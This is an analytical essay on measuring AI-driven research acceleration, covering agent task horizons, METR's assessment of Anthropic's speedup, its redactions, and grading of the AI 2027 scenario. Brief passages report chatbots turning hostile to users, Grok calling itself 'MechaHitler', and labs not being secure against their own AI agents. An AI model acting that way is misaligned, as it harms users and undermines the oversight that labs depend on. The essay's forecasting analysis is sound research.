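At 50% success, the real horizon was growing only a little more slowly than the benchmark's, which doubles about every four months, so the gap would have widened by a factor of about 1.3 over the seven months. At 80% success, it would have widened by a factor of 2.6. On this estimate, agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones, as would happen if a roughly constant share of requests fail for reasons unrelated to length. The 80% figures are the less reliable ones in the table because they extend the curve far below two hours, whereas Naam had OpenAI's actual data on shorter tasks. The October figure matches his 16 minutes partly by luck, since his includes an upward adjustment.

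Changes in what researchers delegate could distort the trend in success rates in either direction. OpenAI found that its researchers were giving agents higher-level and longer tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but a three-hour task from October may still be harder than a three-hour task from March, so the trend would understate how much the agents improved. If researchers became better at avoiding tasks that agents fail, the trend would overstate the improvement.

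Greenblatt had taken a different view of real tasks in the spring, when he estimated in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. He saw no sign that the difference was growing quickly. The 2.2-hour horizon estimated above from OpenAI's logs suggests a larger difference. If the benchmark's 50% horizon is now about a working week, or 40 hours, it is about 18 times as long. Allowing for METR's slow human times could reduce that to a factor of two, which is within Greenblatt's range.

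The larger surprise in Greenblatt's essay was how well AI did on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. He put the 50% horizon on these tasks somewhere between a month and several years, around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had given AI agents two projects that he thought would take people between three and 30 years of work. With an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders along the way, the agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them. They managed this because they could write their own tests, see what failed and keep trying, so a bad decision rarely ruined the project. On a hard AI research task, the same setup made between a few days and just over a week of progress. The agents were poor at finding ideas for that task and deciding which to pursue.

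These findings show that no single task length describes what AI can do. Naam's objection still applies, though, because Redwood Research also observes that little of today's AI research is easy to check in this way. Testing a training method may take an expensive experiment, and somebody has to interpret the result. Agents can write an optimized version of an experiment from an exact specification, build simple internal tools, or test prompts against a cheap benchmark. Speeding up full-scale training looks like the same kind of work, but checking it requires expensive runs.

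Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of a week doesn't mean a company can hand over a week of research and expect it back finished. His evidence on the speed of improvement is much weaker, and AI can give researchers considerable uplift even when its 80% horizon is short. As the three-hour task example showed, an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save a third of a researcher's time if checking is quick.

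### Which measure a forecast should name

A forecast made now should predict the success rate in task logs for tasks of a fixed length and a fixed mix of work. OpenAI's rate for tasks of four to eight hours is the best candidate. It was 35% in October 2026, so it has plenty of room to rise, and the company has published it for more than one date. It relies on estimates of how long each task would take a person, but it doesn't require researchers to judge how much faster AI makes them. The forecast should specify that agents work without help and that each kind of work keeps its October share, and it should explain how to treat unclear outcomes. If OpenAI doesn't publish enough detail to hold the shares constant, the forecast should say in advance how large a change would count.

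This measure would separate the competing views fairly soon. If the 50% horizon in OpenAI's logs keeps doubling every five months and the curve keeps its October shape, the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours will reach about 48% in April 2027. If the doubling time falls to the 3.6 months reported for METR's newest benchmark tasks, the rate will be about 54%. If it rises to the 19 months of the 80% horizon, the rate will be 38%. A change in the mix of work could easily outweigh differences of this size, so it is important to keep the mix fixed.

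Some forecasts, including those that extrapolate coding uplift to an AC, need an uplift figure, which the success rate doesn't give. For these forecasts, OpenAI's headcount question is the best supplement to the success rate, provided that the company asks software engineers separately and keeps the wording the same. Direct reports of speed, like those from Anthropic's staff, are useful mainly for showing how the same group's answers change over time. An occasional short trial with well-paid staff and fixed tasks could then show how far employees' answers are from the truth.

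## Estimating whether AI progress itself has sped up

To check a forecast of research acceleration directly, an assessor has to find out whether models are improving faster than before, and then estimate how much of the change is due to AI. Benchmark scores can show a change of pace but not its cause, so the second step requires evidence from inside the company.

METR tried to answer both questions in its assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026.

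### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. According to thezvi, who quotes much of the report, they received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, headcounts, staff surveys and Anthropic's own analyses. They interviewed about 15 key employees and met frequently with two researchers who specialize in measuring acceleration at the company. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so the benchmark scores for those models are Anthropic's own.

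METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, mainly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. It also found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

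Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view. A doubling is surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, as METR explains in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report. Doubling the overall pace would therefore probably take a remarkable increase in something else.

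### How METR arrived at 1.9x

The benchmark part of the assessment uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which also covers models that the company hasn't released. METR dated the unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could start using them. It then compared the slope of the scores before October 2025 with the slope since.

The later slope was 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways and gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it had in the previous two.

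The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well.

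Such assumptions have a large effect because the index has no natural unit. Recent models gain points at the top of the scale, by solving tasks that earlier models couldn't. The 1.9x estimate falls to about 1.1x if an analyst's assumptions make those points worth 40% less, and rises to about 2.9x if they make them worth 50% more.

Including other labs' models lowers the estimate from 1.9x to 1.4x. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, in which case 1.9x is right for Anthropic and 1.4x for the industry. But the comparison probably includes only the models that rivals have released, which would make 1.4x too low for the industry. 1.4x is still the safer figure for checking a forecast about the leading company, because Anthropic was behind OpenAI for part of the period.

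### Why released models show less of a change

The best public ECI score has stayed close to its trend since 2024, but this can happen even while one company speeds up. Suppose that in October 2025 OpenAI's best model scored 150 and was gaining 15 points a year, while Anthropic's best scored 143 and began gaining 29 points a year. Anthropic would need six months to catch up, and until then the best score would keep rising by 15 points a year. If Anthropic released each model three months after its staff began using it, its released models would need a year to catch up.

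Leaving out unreleased models also makes it harder to distinguish a steeper slope from a single jump. As thezvi concedes, someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a jump with its Mythos model and otherwise improved at the same rate as before. For example, if scores rise steadily by 15 points a year but also jump eight points halfway through one year, that year's gain is 23 points, about 1.5 times the old rate, even though models improve no faster after the jump than before it.

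Models from after the jump are the best evidence on whether the slope also changed. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October. Including them makes a lasting change in slope look more plausible than a jump alone, which METR also argues against. A mixture is still possible, since dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. If that is right, 1.63x is the better figure for predicting next year's progress, because a past jump adds nothing to later growth.

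The evidence comes from very few models. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. These two add little to the evidence from the public models, so the case against a single jump depends mostly on the final Model 3 and Model 4.

### How METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI

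METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The figure is a judgment, not the output of a formula.

METR confidently ruled out one alternative explanation for the change in slope, which was that training compute (the computing power used to train the models) had started growing faster. Steady growth can't explain the change, because AI companies normally use more training compute for each new generation of models.

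METR also weighed internal records against what employees told it. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model reported a 12x uplift, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, though it found the surveys and interviews consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup was due to AI.

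Even if METR is right about the 80%, AI has not doubled Anthropic's pace by itself. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2. AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so without AI the company would now be progressing at 1.2. The AI-attributable acceleration is therefore 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67x. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Total acceleration | AI-attributable, if AI's share is 80% | AI-attributable, if AI's share is 50% |
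|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.23x | 1.13x |
| 2x | 1.67x | 1.33x |
| 3x | 2.14x | 1.5x |

Greenblatt's formula implies that AI would have to make researchers about 4.7 times as productive to speed up progress by a factor of 1.67, assuming computing power and algorithms contribute equally to progress. That productivity gain is much smaller than Anthropic's staff reported in the polls, but much larger than the 1.3x to 1.7x implied by OpenAI's survey answers.

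AI's share must also have been far smaller when the acceleration began. In September 2025, Anthropic's employees reported a coding uplift of only 1.25x. Even if that uplift had applied to all of their work, it would have made overall progress about 7% faster, far too little to explain a slope that almost doubled from October. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

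### Catching up with OpenAI

Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals have already shown to work. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a more specific explanation in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report came out. The 2024 speedup in the best ECI score came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up similarly until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore sped up once, and if large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning explains OpenAI's speedup, it could also explain Anthropic's a year later.

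OpenAI's progress somewhat supports this explanation. Its researchers also rely heavily on AI agents, yet its internal index has risen by only 16.4 points a year since August 2025, close to the industry's rate since 2024. If AI help had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should probably have sped up again. But OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its people until June 2026, so the effect could be too recent to show up in a trend.

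The shape of Anthropic's trend is also hard to reconcile with METR's account. nostalgebraist describes it as roughly linear since the break, although AI's contribution must have been growing all year. On the figures above, a slope of 1.9x adds 0.9 to the old pace. AI could have supplied about 0.07 of that at first and 0.72 by October 2026, if its share was 80% by then. To keep the total constant, the contribution from other causes would have had to shrink at the same rate, from 0.83 to 0.18. That could happen, since the gains from a new training method eventually run out, but it would be quite a coincidence. Alternatively, progress may have been steadily accelerating, with too few scores to show it. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently increased further.

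Data from the next year should help distinguish these explanations. If AI is now the main cause, Anthropic's slope should keep getting steeper as its models improve, and OpenAI's should start getting steeper too. If reinforcement learning is the main cause, there isn't much reason to expect either company to speed up again.

### Staff, spending and research chips

Another objection is that Anthropic simply put more into research. According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the speedup to faster growth in inputs such as spending, but don't settle how much AI contributed.

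METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this objection, because Anthropic also needs researchers and chips for experiments. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speedup. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling both research staff and research chips would double overall progress without any help from AI. The company would need this increase on top of the growth required to maintain its old pace, since new ideas keep getting harder to find.

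Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much the chips could have contributed to faster progress. Its revenue per dollar of computing implies that its spending on computing roughly tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. If the computing power available for research also tripled, and the company needed none of that growth to maintain its pace, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. That increase is about a third of the increase in METR's estimated doubling. The true contribution was probably smaller, because the company did need some of the growth to maintain its pace.

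AI help gives a company a reason to buy more research chips, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Greenblatt's exponents give a similar answer, because if labor and research compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain in proportional terms, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli says his result doesn't depend on this exact formula, but it does depend on whether Anthropic's research compute grew at the same rate as its researchers' productivity.

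For a forecast of recursive self-improvement, it makes sense to count chips separately from AI's contribution, even though AI arguably deserves credit for the chips too, since Anthropic would have had less reason to buy them without it. A better model can start helping researchers as soon as it is ready, whereas chips take time to manufacture and money to buy. If chips explain much of the speedup, a chip shortage could end it. Tadepalli sees this as a reason to favor regulations that restrict research compute.

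The published evidence is compatible with AI having caused between about 40% and 80% of the acceleration. If the total pace has doubled, AI would account for a speedup of between 1.25x and 1.67x.

### The redactions

Outsiders can't narrow that range much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and let METR disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. The public version contains enough AECI data for readers to redraw the chart, but it leaves out the analysis of several bottlenecks and some of the evidence METR used to choose between explanations.

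Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

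McCandlish's argument is reasonable for descriptions of training methods. It is much weaker for totals such as the yearly growth in research staff and research compute, which would let outsiders test AI's share without revealing Anthropic's training methods. He also wrote that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace of progress within weeks, and those totals would be the most useful figures it could include.

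There is some reason to trust METR's account of what it saw. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Skeptics who change their minds after seeing private evidence are more convincing than people who expected the result. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another group with the same access might have reached a different figure.

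### Anthropic's own estimates and its threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, so small differences around 2x affect how the company describes its own acceleration. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found inadequate support for its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the report's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

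The August risk report said publicly that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

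METR's suggestion was right, because nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97x from 2x. With a standard error of 0.3, for example, an estimate of 1.97x would leave a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2x. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high would reduce that chance, but not nearly enough to justify an unqualified "not yet".

According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model, gave a speedup of at least 1.5x. He also cites about 1.7x from the card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, and says that adding newer internal models raised this to METR's 1.9x. The September figure is a lower bound and is compatible with a central estimate near two, so it does not necessarily indicate a decline from August.

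METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

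The dispute over AI's share has little effect on this threshold, which requires only that AI be a plausible cause of a doubling. The choice of baseline matters much more. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, whereas METR's 1.9x uses the whole trend before October 2025. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year instead of 15, the current 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic could still cross the threshold if it expected to reach double the 18-point rate, because the policy covers both expected and observed progress.

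## Scoring reality against the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* makes predictions in dollars, percentages and hours of work, which nobody can average directly. To give the scenario an overall score, its authors convert each prediction into time. They find the point at which the scenario reaches the value observed today, and compare that with how long reality took to get there:

$$\text{relative pace} = \frac{\text{scenario time needed to reach today's observed value}}{\text{real time elapsed}}$$

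Both times start in April 2025, when the scenario came out. If reality took ten months to reach the point the scenario reached in five, the relative pace is 50%. A relative pace above 100% means reality is ahead of the scenario.

### Scoring one metric

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months later. OpenAI got there in October, after about six months:

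$$\frac{2.5}{6} \approx 42\%$$

Lifland gave the project's own figure as 44%. The small difference probably comes from the exact dates.

The valuation score depends heavily on the date of the calculation, because a company's official valuation changes only when it raises money. At the end of December 2025, when OpenAI was still valued at $500 billion, the same calculation gives 2.5 ÷ 9, or 28%. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. If the scenario's leading company grows steadily from $500 billion in June 2025 to $1 trillion in April 2026, it passes $852 billion about ten months into the scenario. OpenAI took 12 months, so the score would be 85%.

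The starting value can have just as large an effect. For SWE-bench Verified, the AI Futures Project started from 72% and compared the scenario's 85% for mid-2025 with a best actual score of 74.5%. Models had gained 2.5 of the 13 points forecast, so the relative pace is about 19% if the scenario's path is a straight line. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* noted that the highest score on the benchmark's own website was 65.4% when the scenario came out. Starting from there, the relative pace is 46%. The result also depends on whether systems may make several attempts at each problem and submit the best one. Claude Opus 4.1 had reached 80% that way by August 2025, which gives a relative pace of 62% from the project's starting value.

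### Combining the scores

The project's February 2026 grading covered 15 numerical predictions and used data up to the end of 2025. The project or Lifland published four of the scores below, and the other two follow from the formula:

| Metric | *AI 2027* | Observed | Relative pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | $18B at the end of 2025 | About $20B | About 113% (calculated) |
| 80% time horizon | Central path in the authors' model | METR's results | 104% |
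| 80% time horizon | Path on the published graph | METR's results | 66% |
| Valuation | $500B in June 2025 | $500B in October 2025 | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% in mid-2025 | 74.5% | About 19% (calculated) |
| Uplift in software research | Rises to 1.9x by the end of 2026 | Authors' estimate | 17% |

The time horizon has two scores because AI 2027's original graph contained an error. The 104% score comes from comparing METR's results with a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The 66% score comes from comparing the same results with the curve in the original graph, so it is the fairer grade of what readers saw. Even the higher score will probably fall, because the model's projected time horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026, nearly four doublings beyond the nine hours that Naam estimated for OpenAI's models.

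Computing power was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the size of the largest training run. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains its public model of late 2025 with 10^27 operations, 50 times as many as GPT-4 needed. The graders' best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were extremely uncertain because companies no longer publish such figures. If they were right, this metric hadn't increased since the scenario began, so its relative pace was zero.

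The graders averaged scores within each category and then across categories. This gave an overall score between 58% and 66%, depending on the method, and they used roughly 65% as the headline figure. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which pulls the direct average up. If those seven averaged 100%, for instance, the other eight averaged 53%. The graders preferred categories because they are mainly uncertain about what a given amount of computing power will achieve, and they can observe AI's capabilities directly. That is a good reason, since companies can buy chips on schedule without getting the expected results.

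The choice of categories still leaves a lot of freedom. The following illustration uses the published scores for uplift (17%), for revenue and valuation combined (80%) and for the time horizon (66% or 104%). It assumes 100% for computing power and 40% for benchmarks:

| Categories included | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All five, time horizon at 66% | 61% | 66% |
| All five, time horizon at 104% | 68% | 80% |
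| Without uplift, time horizon at 66% | 72% | 73% |
| Without uplift or benchmarks, time horizon at 104% | 95% | 100% |

The same evidence can therefore support anything from 61% to full speed. Medians also hide extreme results. If the score for uplift, the metric closest to research acceleration, rose from 17% to 50%, the mean in the top row would rise by almost seven points, but the median wouldn't change.

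### From 65% to 70–90%

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) still used 65% and described events as close to being on track. In July, a note from the project put the figure at "more like 75%". The August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and averaging method, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast.

All of these scores are cumulative, so each one includes the slow months of 2025. The 65% score means reality had covered about 5.9 months of the scenario in the first nine months. The 75% score in mid-August 2026 means it had covered 12.4 months in 16.5. Reality therefore covered 6.5 months of the scenario in the 7.5 months between the two gradings, or 87% of the scenario's pace. The low and high ends of the August range give 76% and 120%.

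The score can rise even as reality falls further behind the scenario. In August the score was 75%, which put reality four months behind, compared with three months at the end of 2025. If the delay had stayed at three months, the score would have risen to about 81%, because the same delay is a smaller share of a longer period.

The AI Futures Project also changed what it counted. It removed its old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 computing figures. It left out the computing budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, because it had too little data. It replaced its single estimate of uplift with two, one for publicly available AI and one for the models that companies use internally.

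Uplift still scored far below most of the other metrics in August. The largest error was in public salience, or how prominent AI is in public opinion. The survey the authors chose for this prediction showed no progress, so the relative pace was zero. They thought AI had plainly become more salient over the year and wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but a forecaster who replaces a measure after a bad result is no longer testing the original prediction. A new survey question should count only from the date the authors choose it.

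### Grading the story

The February self-assessment also graded AI 2027's descriptions of events, without numerical scores, and judged most of those for 2025 to be on pace. AI 2027 predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but struggle to get people to use them widely, which is roughly what happened with OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. It also predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs. The self-assessment judged it right about the agents' growing autonomy but wrong about the chat programs.

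They also recorded some misses. The scenario gave OpenBrain too large a lead over its rivals, at three to nine months. It also expected no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Microsoft's and Google's chatbots turned hostile to users. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but the authors considered this only a potential counterexample because they had excluded behavior that users deliberately provoke, and Grok's was partly provoked.

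In August they judged the scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very close to events. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a high priority. The authors saw no sign of either, though they noted that they aren't experts on China. The scenario was more accurate on two details. It puts the best Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's, and the authors cited an ECI analysis that showed a gap of about seven months. They also still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power.

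AI 2027 also overestimated company security. By this point in the scenario, OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The authors didn't think Anthropic or OpenAI met that standard, because neither was secure against its own AI agents. They added that the companies might do better if the question covered only theft of their models.

These grades are weaker evidence than the numbers. The AI Futures Project concedes that some of the predictions were easy, such as that companies would train models to follow a written specification, which was already happening when the scenario came out. A reader who commented on the grading raised a harder problem, asking how predictions about Agent-1, a model in the scenario, could be mostly correct if nothing like it existed yet. The scenario's graph shows Agent-1 doing tasks that take people between a week and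 a month, far longer than any real model could manage at the end of 2025. The passages marked correct were mostly about how companies train and sell their models, and those predictions can come true years before models are as capable as Agent-1.

### The dispute over the uplift score

The 17% score for uplift, the speedup in algorithmic progress due to AI help, led to a dispute about whether the central part of the forecast was failing. The blogger at Second Thoughts argued that uplift in software research was the most important component of the scenario, and he took the score to mean that uplift was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted. He thought the overall 65% score mostly reflected things not directly related to real-world ability, such as benchmark scores and data centers.

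Lifland replied that uplift, unlike revenue, is an educated guess, and that most of the shortfall came from a revised estimate of the starting value. The authors had written the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI slowed developers down. After the trial, they lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. Kokotajlo replied that the uplift trend had the expected slope but had shifted down as a whole.

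These readings can differ widely, as in this invented example. A scenario has uplift rising steadily from 1.2x to 1.5x over nine months. At the end of that period, graders estimate that actual uplift is 1.25x and now think it started at 1.05x.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative pace from the original starting value | 1.5 months ÷ 9 months | 17% |
| Growth since the revised starting value | 0.20 ÷ 0.30 | 67% |
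| Level compared with the forecast level | 1.25 ÷ 1.5 | 83% |

The blogger had mistaken a score of the first kind for one of the third. The mistake is easy to make, and Lifland made a similar one in his reply by describing progress as 17% *slower* than predicted, which would be a score of 83%. The blogger accepted the explanation and corrected his post.

His broader point still holds after the correction. The metric most closely related to research acceleration had the lowest published score, and the forecasters agree that reality was behind the scenario on it. Their starting value was too high because they overestimated how much AI was already helping, and that is a forecasting error. In the example, reality is seven and a half months behind the scenario, whatever the reason.

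Lifland's reply shows that the 17% is a poor guide to future growth. If uplift is growing at the forecast rate from a lower base, the delay needn't keep getting longer, whereas growth at 17% of the forecast rate would leave reality further behind every month. But his evidence for the growth rate is weak, since the authors estimated both the starting value and the latest value themselves. In a reply to another commenter, one of the authors was appropriately cautious, writing that the method "arguably" graded the scenario unfairly harshly. The best solution is to publish two figures, the score against the original starting value as the grade for the forecast and the growth since the revised starting value as the guide to future growth.

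### Authors as their own graders

*AI 2027* chose the predictions, the categories and the averaging method, and for uplift it also supplied the "observed" value. All of these choices left room for leniency, but in February it mostly wasn't lenient. It used 65% as the headline when it could have defended 75% or 84%, and it kept the starting value that made uplift look worst.

Outsiders who checked individual predictions often scored the scenario more favorably. In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* estimated that reality had taken about five months to cover what the scenario covered in four, or 80% of the predicted pace. A more skeptical commenter calculated that SWE-bench scores had risen by two points a month when the scenario implied three, or 67% of the predicted pace. Both estimates included systems that make several attempts. The project's own figures for SWE-bench give only 19%.

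The August changes deserve more suspicion because they came after the results. The authors dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had one of the worst scores. In the five-category illustration, leaving out benchmarks raises the mean from 61% to 66%. But they also dropped computing predictions, most of which had done well, and that probably lowered the total. They had a reasonable case for dropping both. A prediction for August 2025 can't be used to check whether progress sped up in 2026, and an early miss left in the average permanently would lower every later score.

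It is unclear how much of the rise from 65% came from faster progress and how much from the new selection. The project could have settled this by also calculating the August score with the February method. It published spreadsheets of its predictions and estimates, so an outsider could do most of that calculation.

### "Five months ahead"

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They took the AI-attributable acceleration implied by METR's assessment, about 1.7x, and found when AI speeds up progress that much in the scenario. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi also describes METR's result as several months ahead of the scenario.

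As a relative pace, five months ahead is about 126%, since reality would have covered 24 months of the scenario in 19.

The comparison involves a conversion, because METR's estimate concerns overall progress and the scenario's multipliers concern algorithms only. The scenario's algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI in early 2026, 1.9 times as fast at the end of that year and four times as fast in March 2027. If algorithms and computing power each account for half of progress, an overall acceleration of 1.67x needs algorithms to improve 2.3 times as fast. Assuming steady growth between the scenario's dates, the position of reality in October 2026 would be:

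| Total acceleration | AI's share | AI-attributable acceleration | Speedup in algorithms | Compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 80% | 1.23x | 1.5x | About 8 months behind |
| 2x | 50% | 1.33x | 1.7x | About 3 months behind |
| 2x | 80% | 1.67x | 2.3x | About 3 months ahead |
| 3x | 80% | 2.14x | 3.3x | About 5 months ahead |

With METR's central figures, this rough method gives a lead of three months, which would be longer if algorithms account for less than half of progress. The range matters more than the exact number of months. The top row is within METR's range for total acceleration, so reality could be well behind the scenario on this metric without contradicting METR's report.

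Uplift went from one of the worst metrics in August to the best in November, probably mostly because of new information about the same companies. In August, Kokotajlo relied partly on Greenblatt's 1.7x figure for researchers' productivity, which under Greenblatt's formula speeds up overall progress by only about 1.17x. METR's 1.67x figure in November came from inside Anthropic and used a different method. The 1.17x and 1.67x figures aren't on the same scale, so the difference between them doesn't measure how fast uplift grew.

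Because the aggregate score is an average, reality can be behind the scenario overall and ahead of it on one metric. In the five-category illustration, replacing the 17% for uplift with 126% raises the mean from 61% to 82%. Reality would still be behind overall, even with uplift, the most important metric, five months ahead.

The combination is odd because in *AI 2027* models speed up research after they become able to do very long tasks. If METR's estimate is right, the speedup arrived while models could handle only much shorter tasks than the scenario assumed, and the lag in time horizons is weak evidence of when research will accelerate. If the estimate is too high, time horizons are the better guide, and progress is behind the scenario's schedule.

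Outsiders have no good way to choose between these explanations while so much of METR's report is redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Cotra as wanting "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Until Anthropic publishes more, graders should give the overall score both with and without METR's estimate, so that the result doesn't depend on one redacted report.

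## Comparing rival forecasts on the same indicators

A forecast can match the data without gaining support from it, because people who disagree with the forecast may have predicted the same data. To judge whether good scores for *AI 2027* count in its favor, we need to know what people who expected slower progress predicted for the same indicators.

### When a good fit counts as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the support:

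$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{fast forecast is right})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{slow forecast is right})}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that a fast forecast has AI automating coding by 2028, a slow one has it happening after 2040, and someone considers them equally likely. These are invented probabilities for two indicators:

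| Result | Fast forecast | Slow forecast | Likelihood ratio | New belief in the fast forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark passes 80% | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Coding benchmark stays below 80% | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Agents finish half of day-long tasks | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% |
| Agents finish less than half | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 32% |

If the benchmark passes 80%, belief in the fast forecast should rise by only three percentage points, because both forecasters expected that result. The task success rate is a much better test, even though the fast forecaster was less sure about it than about the benchmark, because the slow forecaster thought a high rate was unlikely.

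### Forecasts made for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted AI progress for the coming year in a survey by AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last column below gives the share of people's 80% intervals that contained the result, which should be about 80% if they judged their uncertainty well:

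| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
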